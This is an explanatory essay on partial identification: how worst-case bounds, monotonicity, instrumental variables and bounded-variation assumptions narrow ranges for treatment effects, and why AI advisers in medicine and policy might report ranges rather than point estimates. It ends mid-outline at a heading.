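# Acting on bounds rather than point estimates in high-stakes decisions advised by AI

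## What a bound is and why more data may not narrow it

Choices in medicine and public policy rest on estimates of what each option would achieve. Analysts usually give a point estimate, which is a single number. Often, though, the data show only that the true value lies within a range, whose two ends are its bounds. Economists and statisticians call the study of such ranges partial identification, and decision theorists study how to choose when a range does not show which option is better. Both subjects matter for AI systems that advise doctors and officials, because such a system could report a range, a probability or only a recommendation.

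Suppose a clinic asks an AI adviser which of two treatments, A or B, to give everyone with a certain illness. The clinic supplies 1,000 past records. Doctors gave A to 600 patients, of whom 420 (70%) recovered, and B to the other 400, of whom 240 (60%) recovered. Each record shows only the outcome of the treatment that patient received. How a patient who took B would have fared on A is a counterfactual outcome, which nobody can observe. B could be the better treatment despite its lower recovery rate if, for example, doctors kept it for the sickest patients.

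If all 1,000 patients had taken A, at least 420 would have recovered, because 420 took it and recovered. At most 820 would have recovered, because 180 took it and did not. The records therefore place A's recovery rate between 42% and 82%. The 40-point gap corresponds to the 400 patients who never took A.

### Sampling error and identification

The 70% figure also has sampling error, since another 600 patients on A would have recovered at a slightly different rate. This error shrinks as the sample grows. The usual 95% margin is about 3.7 percentage points with 600 patients and about 0.4 with 60,000. A larger sample does not narrow the gap left by the counterfactual outcomes. If the clinic finds 100,000 records with the same proportions, they will include 42,000 patients who recovered on A, 18,000 who took it and did not recover, and 40,000 who never took it, so the bounds will still be 42%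 and 82%. A limit that remains however large the sample grows is called an identification problem.

A simulation in the teaching slides *Partial Identification* shows the same pattern. The interval for the average effect of job training on employment is 1.0 wide with either 100 or 5,000 records. With more records, its ends only vary less from one simulated sample to the next.

The formal distinction goes back to Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and asked what that researcher still could not learn. He wrote that identification concerns "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

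Koopmans's first example is a market in which the researcher sees only prices and quantities sold. Each observation lies where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift unpredictably from one period to the next. Suppose that for each one-unit rise in price, buyers want 3 fewer units and sellers offer 3 more. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. In this false equation, buyers want only 1 fewer unit for each one-unit rise in price. A different mixture yields a false supply equation. More sales records can't reveal which pair is true, because any price and quantity that satisfy the two true equations also satisfy a weighted sum of them, so the false pair fits every observation equally well.

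A different kind of information can narrow the bound. Suppose that rainfall affects the harvest but not what buyers want. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations then contains rainfall, which doesn't belong in a demand equation, so the mixture can't be mistaken for the true demand equation. If both assumptions hold, a large enough sample that includes rainfall records determines the demand line. The supply line stays as uncertain as before.

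*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that missing data pose the same problem. Approaching more people at the same response rate leaves the same share of answers missing, and a larger trial still doesn't show each patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive. The main US household labour survey had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025, down from nearly 90% a decade earlier, and recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they approach. Only different data, such as tax or benefit records for people who refused to state their income, or assumptions about the missing group can narrow the bound.

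A well-run randomised trial gives good grounds for assuming that the patients on treatment B would, on average, have responded to treatment A as the patients on A did, because chance alone decides who gets A. Those grounds are weaker when patients drop out or do not take the treatment they were assigned.

In the early months of COVID-19, health services mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, so nobody knew how many untested people had caught the virus. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports bounds that Manski and Francesca Molinari computed for Illinois. They assumed that untested people had a lower infection rate than tested people, and they put limits on the error rate of the swab tests. Even under these assumptions, the share of the state's population infected by 24 April 2020 could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 52.5%, and the share of infected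 people who died could have been anywhere from zero to 3.3%.

### From a range to a decision

A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values, called the identified set, that is smaller than the full range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point. For treatment A, the identified set runs from 42% to 82%, while the logically possible range is 0% to 100%.

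To decide, the clinic must consider both treatments together. Decision theorists use the term "state of nature" for each possible truth that the decision maker cannot rule out. In one state, A would cure 45% of all patients and B would cure 80%. In another, A would cure 80% and B would cure 30%. The 1,000 records are equally consistent with both states. The clinic also needs a measure of how good an outcome is, which economists call welfare. Here, welfare is the share of patients who recover. In a real clinic, it would also include side effects, so the treatment with the higher recovery rate could produce lower welfare.

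An AI adviser might give a probability of recovery instead of a range. Its probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen, so that 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of recovery do recover. Checking this requires recorded outcomes, and there are none for how patients who took B would have done on A. An adviser could therefore be perfectly calibrated for the patients who took A and badly wrong about what A would have done for those who took B. This possibility is part of the dispute over whether advisers should report probabilities or ranges.

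### The price of a stronger assumption

The adviser could reach a single number for A by assuming that the patients on B would have recovered on A at the same 70% rate. This is a version of the assumption that data are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is observed is unrelated to the value itself, given the recorded characteristics. But nothing in the records supports it. Charles Manski, the economist most closely associated with partial identification, calls the principle behind this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) restates it from his 2003 book: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

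The law is hard to dispute when one assumption implies another. The claim that exactly 70% of the patients on B would have recovered on A cannot be more likely to be true than the claim that between 60% and 80% would have. But the law does not rank two assumptions when neither implies the other, and it does not determine how much a given assumption reduces credibility. Manski treats credibility as subjective and offers no scale for it. The law therefore supports a modest practice of first working out what the data imply under assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, and only then what stronger ones would add.

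Analysts often instead adopt whatever assumptions yield an exact answer and report it without qualification. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) coined the term "incredible certitude" for this habit, using "incredible" to mean "not believable". He distinguishes six types, three of which matter most for an adviser on treatments or policies.

A conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may be wrong. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, announced that the pending health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. Its 25-page letter gave no margin of error, and the press repeated the figure as fact. The office gave a range only for the following decade, "a broad range" of between a quarter and a half per cent of national income,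 although the estimate for the first decade was uncertain too.

Dueling certitudes are exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. In 2010, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, calculated that the same legislation would raise them by $562 billion. The $700 billion difference came from replacing the office's assumptions, and he did not claim that its arithmetic was wrong.

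Something similar can happen with treatment records. In 1998 Manski and Daniel Nagin studied young offenders in Utah. Judges had confined some in residential facilities and sent others to treatment in the community. With no assumption about how judges chose, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending least likely, the records implied that confining everyone would increase crime compared with treating everyone in the community. If judges confined only the offenders they thought high-risk, the same records implied the opposite. Manski and Nagin printed all three results, so readers could see that the conclusions differed only because of the assumptions about judges. The clinic has the same problem, with doctors in place of judges and patients in place of offenders.

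Wishful extrapolation applies a finding from one setting to another on an assumption that nobody can defend. Manski's example is drug approval, where the longest trials before approval typically run for two or three years. A trial of a heart drug may therefore measure cholesterol and blood pressure instead of the outcomes that matter, heart attacks and length of life. The participants are also volunteers, who may respond differently from other patients. The clinic has a mild form of this problem because its bounds describe past patients and help with future ones only if the two groups are alike.

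Manski blames much of this on incentives, because journals reward strong findings and officials want simple answers. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson demands a single number.

Software can reproduce the same habits. Dominitz and Manski found that published machine-learning research mostly fills gaps in data with invented values, assuming the data are missing at random, and found no use of weaker assumptions that lead to bounds. That is probably too sweeping, since Manski himself credits computer scientists with contributions to partial identification. But their underlying point does not depend on the survey. A more capable system may find a better assumption or a more useful dataset, but no amount of computation can recover an outcome missing from the clinic's records.

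### Early work on bounds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the idea to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a line relating two quantities when measurement error affects the data. In 1951 Maurice Fréchet worked out what separate facts about two characteristics imply about their combination. For example, if 60% of voters are over 40 and 50% own a home, then between 10% and 50% are homeowners over 40. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey considered how large the error of a survey estimate could be if some people did not answer and nothing were known about why. Cochran backed away from the suggestion in 1977, judging that the resulting values were too large to be useful.

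That verdict lasted a long time, and it helped keep attention on sampling error, which statisticians could make small. Mosteller and Elashoff, in *Errors*, record the complaint that this emphasis had led statisticians to neglect other errors that were often more important. The perception that bounds are too wide persists, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) gives it as a possible reason why partial identification is still a niche subject in political science. The paper addresses a later version of Fréchet's problem, estimating opinion in small regions when the census gives the distribution of each characteristic but not of their combinations. The bounds were narrow in its two applications, to Swiss referendums and to American opinion on same-sex marriage. Width depends on the problem, so an analyst has to compute the bounds to know how wide they are. When they are wide, narrowing them with an unsupported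 assumption adds no information about the world.

Systematic work on bounds began with Manski's papers of 1989 on missing outcomes and 1990 on treatments. Until then, econometricians had mostly treated identification as a yes-or-no matter, so if the data and assumptions didn't fix a quantity exactly, the analyst needed stronger assumptions. Manski's paper of 2000, which he quotes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), connected this work with choice. It argued that identification problems create ambiguity for decision makers, meaning uncertainty that a probability distribution may not express. On this view, a range that included both good and bad effects of a treatment was a reason to study how to choose under ambiguity, not a failure of the research.

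### The order of work

In the sequence Molinari describes, the analyst first computes the whole range of values consistent with the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. An assumption may shrink the range to a point, but that is not the aim. In both steps, the analyst treats the proportions in the data as exact. The analyst then accounts for sampling error, which widens the range because the clinic has only 1,000 records.

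If one treatment is better in every remaining state of nature, the choice is easy. If not, the clinic needs a criterion for choosing, such as minimizing the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. The final report should give the range and the assumptions behind it along with the recommendation, so that a doctor who thinks the sickest patients got B can drop the assumption that they did not and see the resulting range.

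## Computing the widest range the data allow

The range of 42% to 82% for the clinic's treatment A came from counting patients. The same calculation works for the average of any outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value. Economists call the results worst-case bounds, because the analyst assumes nothing about the missing outcomes.

### Missing outcomes

Suppose that a study scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and that some scores are missing. With survival, a patient who lives scores 1, a patient who dies scores 0, and the average is the share who survive. The law of iterated expectations, a basic rule of probability, splits the average for the whole group into two parts:

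average = (average of observed outcomes × share observed) + (average of missing outcomes × share missing)

A large enough sample reveals every term on the right except the average of the missing outcomes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in 0 gives the lower bound, and putting in 1 gives the upper bound:

lower bound = average of observed outcomes × share observed

upper bound = lower bound + share missing

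The width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing. If 20% are missing and the observed average is 0.7, the bounds are 0.56 and 0.76. Manski's 1989 paper uses this method.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, used a long-running US survey of people born between 1957 and 1964 to compute the widest range the data allow for the share of this population that had a job in 1991. Of the 6,812 people in the random sample, 4,332 said they had a job and 1,224 said they did not. The other 1,256 gave no answer, including 701 who had never been interviewed for the survey. If none of the 1,256 had a job, the employment rate was 64%, and if all of them did, it was 82%. The range is 18 percentage points wide, whereas sampling error moves each end by little more than one point.

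### Treatments that patients did not receive

Manski's 1990 paper applies the same method to counterfactual outcomes. Suppose a hospital treats a more dangerous illness than the clinic's, also with a choice between two treatments, A and B. Its records show which treatment each of 1,000 patients received and whether the patient survived.

| Treatment | Patients who received it | Survivors among them | Survival if all 1,000 had received it |
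|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 420 (60%) | 42% to 72% |
| B | 300 | 240 (80%) | 24% to 94% |

As with the clinic's records, the lower and upper bounds for A come from adding none or all of the 300 patients who took B to A's 420 survivors. The range for B is wider because 700 patients have no recorded outcome for it. Although B has the higher survival rate in the records, its lower bound is below A's.

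The effect of B over A is the survival rate if everyone took B minus the rate if everyone took A. Its lowest possible value is B's lower bound minus A's upper bound, 0.24 − 0.72 = −0.48. Its highest is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound, 0.94 − 0.42 = 0.52. Giving all 1,000 patients B instead of A could therefore have led to as many as 480 more deaths or as many as 520 fewer.

This range has a width of exactly 1, whatever the records contain. The range for each treatment is as wide as the share of patients who did not take it. With only two treatments, every patient missed exactly one, so the two shares add up to 1. The effect must lie between −1 and 1, and any range of width 1 within those limits includes zero. Worst-case bounds alone therefore never show which of the two treatments is better. Even if every patient on B had lived and every patient on A had died, the bounds would be 0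 and 1. The effect could still be zero because doctors might have given B only to patients who would have lived on either treatment, and A only to patients who would have died on either.

Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, proves this for any outcome with a lowest and a highest value. If some patients took a third treatment, the range for B over A is even wider, because those patients have no recorded outcome for either A or B. The result also holds within every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, so sorting the records by age or severity does not help. Manski adds that a planner can still choose a treatment, but cannot claim from the records alone that it is the best.

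### Randomised trials with missing outcomes

A randomised trial can give much narrower bounds. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns 500 patients to each treatment and loses track of 50 in each group. Apart from sampling error, each group represents all the patients, so the only outcomes missing for each treatment are those of the 50 lost patients. If 270 of the 450 remaining patients on A survived, A's survival rate is between 54% and 64%. If 360 of the 450 on B survived, B's is between 72% and 82%. The effect of B is then between 8 and 28 percentage points, so B is better whatever happened to the missing patients. The range is 20 points wide because its width is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups, 10% each.

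Drug trial analysts already calculate one end of this range. According to *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), they usually fill in missing outcomes in the way least favourable to the new treatment, and the European Medicines Agency recommends this as a check on the main result. If B is the new treatment, the hospital would count its missing patients on B as dead and its missing patients on A as alive, which gives the lower end, 8 points. Counting them the opposite way gives the upper end, 28 points.

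The bounds are much wider when many outcomes are missing. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied how Job Corps, a residential training programme for disadvantaged Americans aged 16 to 24, affected hourly wages. In the mid-1990s the US government funded an evaluation that randomly assigned eligible applicants to either a group that could enrol or a control group that could not enrol for three years. Only people with jobs have wages, and at least 40% of the sample still had no job four years later.

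Random assignment did not solve this problem, because the programme also changed who had a job. Its employed participants might have differed from the employed members of the control group even if training did nothing for wages. Lee used a method that Horowitz and Manski published in 2000 to compute worst-case bounds on the wage effect, which ranged from a 75% fall to an 80% rise. With further assumptions, Lee could rule out falls of more than 3.7% and rises of more than 11.2%, even after allowing for sampling error.

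### Missing patient characteristics

Doctors often want to know how well a treatment works for a particular group, such as patients with impaired kidneys. Horowitz and Manski (2000) bound the difference between two treatments within such a group when a trial has missing outcomes and characteristics. They make no assumption about why the data are missing. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* calls their work a notable exception in a field with few papers.

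A missing characteristic is harder to handle than a missing outcome, because the analyst does not know who belongs in the group. Suppose 100 patients took a treatment and 80 have complete records. Of these 80, 40 had impaired kidneys, and 20 of those 40 survived. If the hospital knows that exactly 10 of the other 20 patients had impaired kidneys, but does not know whether those 10 survived, the survival rate for patients with impaired kidneys lies between 20 out of 50 and 30 out of 50, or 40% and 60%. If it knows neither the kidney status nor the outcome of the other 20, all of them might belong to the group, so the rate lies between 20 out of 60 and 40 out of 60, or 33% and 67%.

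Now suppose the hospital knows that 15 of the 20 survived and 5 died, but does not know who had impaired kidneys. The survival rate is lowest, at 20 out of 45 (44%), if all 5 who died had impaired kidneys and none of the 15 survivors did. It is highest, at 35 out of 55 (64%), if all 15 survivors had impaired kidneys and none of the 5 who died did. In each calculation the analyst has to consider who might be in the group as well as how they might have fared.

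Horowitz and Manski had the same problem with the unemployment rate, which is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). Among the people who answered in 1991, 297 of the 4,629 in the labour force were unemployed, a rate of 6.4%. Nobody knew how many of the 1,256 who did not answer were in the labour force. The bounds on the unemployment rate are 5% and 26%.

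For white men the bounds were wider, at 4% and 36%. The survey never interviewed 701 people in its sample, and the data don't rule out that all of them were white men in the labour force. A group's bounds widen as its share of the known cases shrinks, because the people who might belong to it start to outnumber those who certainly do. This matters for any adviser, human or AI, that uses incomplete records to tailor recommendations to narrow groups of patients.

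### Mistakes in the calculation

A common error is to compute two bounds separately and then combine them, ignoring how they are related. If everyone in the survey sample who did not answer was unemployed, 1,553 people were unemployed. If everyone who did not answer was outside the labour force, the labour force was 4,629. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper bound of 34% for the unemployment rate, but this counts the same people as both unemployed and outside the labour force, which is impossible. If all of them were unemployed, the labour force would be 5,885 and the rate would be 26%.

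Subtracting one range from the other was safe for the hospital's records because, without further assumptions, the unknown outcomes behind one range don't limit those behind the other. A's range depends on how the patients who took B would have fared on A, and B's range depends on how the patients who took A would have fared on B.

Statisticians call bounds sharp when they are the tightest that the data and assumptions allow. A simple way to check is to find, for each end of the range, a full set of missing values that would produce it. No set of answers from the 1,256 people would produce an unemployment rate of 34%, so that bound is not sharp.

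Bounds can also be too narrow, for instance when the analyst leaves out some of the missing people. Researchers who use long-running surveys often count only the people who took part in the first round. In the employment example, this reduces the share missing from 18% to 9% and narrows the range to between 71% and 80%. That range is correct for people who would agree to a first interview, but it doesn't cover people who would not. A hospital would make the same mistake if it left out patients who never returned after their first appointment.

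If an outcome has no natural limits, a missing value could be any number, and the worst-case bounds on the average are infinitely far apart. Some analysts therefore use the lowest and highest values in the sample as limits. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) does this for the value of households' farm animals, which ranged from $0 to $59,304 among the households that answered. If a tenth of the values were missing in each of two groups, the bounds on the difference between their averages would be almost $12,000 apart. Even these bounds assume that no missing household's animals were worth more than $59,304.

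When an outcome such as length of life has no fixed limit, it often helps to bound something other than its average. The share of patients who live at least five years must lie between 0 and 1, so its bounds are only as far apart as the share of values missing. The median also has useful bounds when fewer than half the values are missing. If 20% are missing, the median for everyone lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the observed values, however extreme the missing ones are. But a hospital that cares about average length of life can't simply use the median instead, since a treatment could raise one and lower the other.

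### What software does

The hospital's bounds need only arithmetic, but problems with more variables usually need software. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares methods on simulated data, explains the technique behind several of the programs. For the hospital, the technique sorts patients by the treatment they took and by how they would fare on each treatment. Patients who took either treatment might survive on both, on neither, only on A or only on B, which makes eight types. Nobody can observe how many patients belong to each type, but the records restrict the numbers. For example, each of the 420 patients who took A and lived would survive either on both treatments or only on A.

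The effect of B over A is the share of patients who survive only on B minus the share who survive only on A. A linear program, a standard method for this kind of problem, finds the largest and smallest effects across all the numbers of each type that the data allow. The effect is largest, at 52 percentage points, if the 280 patients who died on A would have lived on B and the 240 who lived on B would have died on A. It is smallest, at −48 points, if the 420 who lived on A would have died on B and the 60 who died on B would have lived on A. These are the same bounds as before.

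The same method can answer questions that subtraction cannot, such as what share of patients would survive on B but not on A. From the hospital's records, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 52%. Even a perfect trial in which 60% survived on A and 80% on B would only narrow it to between 20% and 40%. At least 20% must survive only on B to account for the difference between the treatments, and the share cannot exceed the 40% who die on A. Likewise, a treatment with no average effect may help some patients and harm an equal number.

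The program causaloptim takes a diagram whose arrows show which variables may affect which others, and returns formulas for the bounds that the analyst can apply to any suitable dataset. Another program, autobound, also takes the data and returns the bounds as numbers. Both work only with variables that have a limited number of categories. Maringgele blames the limited use of bounds partly on a lack of accessible software, and released a Python package, CausalBoundingEngine, that runs these programs and several others in the same way.

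The diagram needs as much scrutiny as the result. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another, so a range may be narrow because somebody forgot to draw an arrow. Maringgele also warns that bounds provably sharp under their assumptions may fail to contain the true value in simulations. One useful test is to run the program on a case with a known answer. With the hospital's records and no extra assumptions, it should return bounds of −0.48 and 0.52.

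### The objection that the bounds are too wide

Cochran complained that such ranges are too wide to be useful, and this is sometimes true. If 2% of the people a pollster approaches respond, and 52% of those favour a candidate, the worst-case bounds on the candidate's support are 1% and 99%. Dominitz and Manski report that more than 40% of the income data are missing in the main US household labour survey, so the bounds on the share of people below any given income are more than 40 percentage points apart.

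A range of 1% to 99% is too wide to forecast an election, but it shows that the poll's headline figure comes almost entirely from assumptions about the people who did not respond. Similarly, when an AI adviser reads the hospital's records and reports that B raises survival by 20 points, that figure relies on the assumption that the counterfactual outcomes are missing at random, which no one can confirm from the records.

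Comparing a point estimate with the bounds can also expose an assumption that the analyst did not know about. Survey organisations publish weights, which count some respondents more heavily to make up for people who did not answer. Horowitz and Manski applied the published weights to the employment data and got a rate of 79.6%. This is within the bounds, but it is right only if 87% of the people who did not answer had jobs, compared with 78% of those who did. Other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have had jobs beforehand than people who stayed.

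Weights can even produce an impossible estimate. If everyone in a group answered the survey, the group's employment rate needs no correction, but weights designed for the whole survey may still change it. Apart from sampling error, an estimate outside the worst-case bounds is wrong no matter what the missing people would have said.

The width also shows how much the range would narrow with better data. If the survey had traced half of the people who did not answer, the range for the employment rate would have shrunk from 18 points to 9.

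Starting from the widest range also shows what each assumption contributes. In a numerical example in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), the bounds on a treatment's effect are −0.07 and 0.35 before the analyst makes any assumption about how the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. An assumption about the direction of that difference narrows them to about 0 and 0.33. If the analyst also assumes that, in each treatment group, at most 80% of the missing outcomes are missing for reasons connected with the outcome itself, the bounds become 0.03 and 0.29. The conclusion that the treatment has a positive effect therefore depends on the 80% limit.

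## Narrowing the range with assumptions that can be defended

From the hospital's records alone, the effect of B over A could be anywhere between −48 and +52 percentage points. To narrow this range, an analyst has to assume something about how patients would have fared on the treatment they did not take. The main assumptions, roughly from weakest to strongest, are monotonicity, instrumental variables, bounded variation and missing at random. Missing at random is a special case of bounded variation, so it is stronger. The place of instrumental variables in the order is less certain, because an instrument may be easy to defend at one hospital and impossible to defend at another.

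### Monotonicity

A monotonicity assumption specifies the direction of a difference but not its size. One such assumption is that doctors gave B mostly to sicker patients. If so, the patients on B would have done no better on A than the patients who took A, so at most 60% of them would have survived. Likewise, at least 80% of the patients on A would have survived on B. A's range shrinks to 42% to 60% and B's to 80% to 94%, so B is better by 20 to 52 percentage points.

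If doctors instead kept B for healthier patients, both inequalities reverse. A then lies between 60% and 72%, B between 24% and 80%, and the effect between −48 and +20 points. The answer depends on how the doctors chose, as it did with the Utah judges. Measurements taken before treatment can help show this. If the patients on B were older and had worse test results, it is plausible that doctors kept B for sicker patients, although they may also have reacted to something they never recorded.

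An analyst can also assume monotonicity in the treatments' effects, meaning that B never kills a patient who would have survived on A. Then the 420 patients who survived on A would also have survived on B, and the 60 who died on B would also have died on A. This puts A between 42% and 66%, B between 66% and 94%, and the effect between 0 and 52 points. The assumption is reasonable if B is A plus closer monitoring, and much less so if B is a different drug with its own side effects. An analyst who makes this assumption cannot present "B does no harm" as a finding, because the analysis assumed it from the start.

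### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is a recorded characteristic that affects which treatment people receive but is unrelated to how they would respond to each treatment. Rainfall in Koopmans's market was similar because it shifted supply without shifting demand.

In Manski's medical example, the instrumental variable is the clinician. Three clinicians treat different patients, and the worst-case bounds on survival are 0.4 to 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second's and 0.5 to 1 for the third's. If the three groups would respond alike, their shared survival rate must lie in all three ranges, which puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. Economists call this an intersection bound. Its lower end comes from the widest of the three ranges, while the narrowest has no effect on it, so data that look uninformative alone can still be worth adding.

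Sometimes the ranges do not overlap. If the third clinician's range were 0.65 to 1, it would contain no survival rate between 0.2 and 0.6. Unless sampling error explains it, an empty intersection proves that the assumption is false. Perhaps the clinicians see different kinds of patients, or one of them gives the treatment more skilfully. An overlap does not prove the assumption true, because groups that respond differently can still have overlapping ranges.

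Manski and the economist John Pepper proposed a weaker version in 2000, the monotone instrumental variable, which only ranks the groups. Suppose the first clinician sees the sickest patients and the third the healthiest. The first clinician's patients then survive no more often than the second's, so the range for both groups is 0.4 to 0.6. The third group's range stays at 0.5 to 1. These ranges are less informative than 0.5 to 0.6 for everyone, but they allow for differences in severity between the clinicians' patients.

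Now suppose that two doctors treated the hospital's 1,000 patients, 500 each.

| Doctor | Took A | Survived on A | Took B | Survived on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 270 | 50 | 40 |
| Second | 250 | 150 | 250 | 200 |

The first doctor's records put A's survival rate between 54% and 64%, and the second's put it between 30% and 80%. For B, the ranges are 8% to 98% and 40% to 90%. If the two groups of patients would respond alike, A's survival rate lies between 54% and 64% and B's between 40% and 90%. The effect of choosing B over A is then between −24 and +36 percentage points, a range of 60 points instead of 100.

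The range narrows because the two doctors have different prescribing habits. If one had given everyone A and the other had given everyone B, both survival rates would be known exactly, apart from sampling error, as in a randomised trial. The best evidence for the assumption is a rota that assigns patients to whichever doctor is on duty, together with a check that the two groups were similar before treatment. Neither the rota nor the check can rule out that the doctor who prefers B also provides better care in other ways.

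### A precise answer for some of the patients

Many researchers would calculate a single number from the same table. Of the first doctor's patients, 62% survived, compared with 70% of the second's. The first doctor gave B to 10% of patients and the second gave it to 50%. Suppose that every patient who would have received B from the first doctor would also have received it from the second. Then the 8-point difference in survival comes entirely from the 40% of patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. B must have raised their survival rate by 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 points.

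Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced this quantity, the local average treatment effect, in 1994. The people whose treatment depends on the instrumental variable are called compliers. The other 60% of the hospital's patients would have received the same treatment from either doctor, and the estimate doesn't cover them. Ten percent of all patients would always have received B. Of these, 80% survive on B and an unknown share would survive on A, so B's effect on them is between −20 and +80 points. Half of all patients would always have received A, on which 60% survive, so B's effect on them is between −60 and +40 points. Averaging over all three groups gives −24 to +36 points, the same as the intersection bounds.

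Manski considers the local average treatment effect irrelevant to policy, and in 1996 he regarded it as little more than an algebraic curiosity. He thinks that when researchers realise they cannot credibly estimate the effect they need, they switch to one they can, and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". He quotes the statistician John Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question" over an exact answer to the wrong one.

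Supporters of such methods, including Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, call their spread a credibility revolution. They follow the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that a study should first be sound for the people it covers and only then be judged on whether it applies to others. Sometimes the people a study covers are also the ones who matter for the question at hand. In 1990 Angrist studied how being drafted during the Vietnam War affected the lifetime earnings of draftees, who were the right group to study for deciding whether veterans had been adequately compensated.

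Manski's objection is strong when a hospital must choose one treatment for everybody, but weaker when the hospital is writing guidance only for cases on which its doctors disagree, since 20 points is then close to the number it needs. Even then, the hospital could not identify individual compliers, because a patient's record does not show what the other doctor would have done. Reporting the 20 points together with the range for all patients takes almost no extra work and gives the hospital a relevant figure for either decision.

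### Bounded variation

A bounded-variation assumption limits how far the average of the missing outcomes may lie from the average of the observed ones. Dominitz and Manski, who apply it to election polls among other things, allow different limits above and below. The simplest version uses one number, d, for both. If the missing average is within d of the observed average, then

average for everyone = observed average ± (d × share missing)

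as long as the missing average stays between 0 and 1. For the hospital, A's survival rate is 0.60 ± 0.3d, because 30% of patients did not take A. B's is 0.80 ± 0.7d, because 70% did not take B.

| Limit d | Survival on A | Survival on B | Effect of B over A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| 0.1 | 57% to 63% | 73% to 87% | +10 to +30 |
| 0.2 | 54% to 66% | 66% to 94% | 0 to +40 |
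| 0.3 | 51% to 69% | 59% to 94% | −10 to +43 |
| No limit | 42% to 72% | 24% to 94% | −48 to +52 |

When d is 0.2 or more, B's upper end stays at 94%, because that would be the survival rate if every patient on A had survived on B.

The records show that B is better for any d below 0.2. At 0.2 the two treatments might be equally good, and above 0.2 A might be better. The breakdown point is therefore 0.2, the value of d at which the assumption becomes too weak to support the conclusion that B is better.

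The breakdown point of 0.2 equals the difference between the two observed survival rates, as it always does with two treatments and the same limit for both. At that limit, the patients who took A might have survived at a rate of 60% on either treatment, and the patients who took B at a rate of 80% on either. The treatments would then be equally good, and the whole difference in the records would come from the patients. A reader who wants to dispute the conclusion therefore has to argue that the two groups' chances of survival on the same treatment differed by at least 20 points.

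The limits can differ between the two treatments. Raising the limit on B's missing outcomes by 0.1 lowers B's lower bound by 7 points, whereas raising the limit on A's by the same amount raises A's upper bound by only 3. If the hospital is confident that the limit for A is 0.1, B remains better until the limit for B reaches about 0.24. Evidence about how the patients on A would have fared on B is therefore worth more than twice as much as evidence about how the patients on B would have fared on A.

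### Right-to-carry gun laws

Bounded variation is also useful where there is no obvious comparison group. Right-to-carry laws let people carry concealed handguns in public, and American researchers have argued for decades about whether the laws raise or lower crime. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2014) found that the estimated effects varied substantially with the modelling assumptions.

For example, suppose the murder rate in a state that adopts such a law rises from 8 to 9 per 100,000 people, while the rate in a neighbouring state without one rises from 10 to 12. A comparison over time suggests the law added 1 murder per 100,000. A comparison between the states afterwards suggests it prevented 3. Comparing the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences, suggests it prevented 1. Each method assumes that some difference would have been exactly zero without the law. The comparison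 over time assumes that the state's rate would not have changed, the comparison between states assumes that the two rates would have been equal, and difference-in-differences assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount.

*How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) replaced these zeros with limits on how much crime rates may vary across time and between states. In the invented example, if the first state's rate would have moved by at most 0.5 without the law, the law added between 0.5 and 1.5 murders per 100,000. If the limit is 1.5, the effect could range from 0.5 fewer murders to 2.5 more. The breakdown point for the conclusion that the law increased murder is 1. If we instead limit the difference between the two states' changes to 0.5, we conclude that the law prevented between 0.5 and 1.5 murders. The two ranges do not overlap, so at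 least one of the limits of 0.5 must be wrong, even if both look modest.

Manski and Pepper applied the method to violent and property crimes, using data from Virginia, which had adopted such a law, and Maryland and Illinois, which had not at the time. Under the limits they thought worth considering, the law increased some crimes and decreased others, and for some crimes the effect changed over time. Later research by others has mostly concluded that such laws increase violent crime.

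Evidence from before the law can help set the limits in a problem like this. If two states' murder rates regularly drifted apart by 2 per 100,000 while neither had a right-to-carry law, a limit of 0.5 is hard to defend. A steady gap before the law is weaker support for a tight limit, because whatever led one state to pass the law may also have changed its crime rate.

### Missing at random

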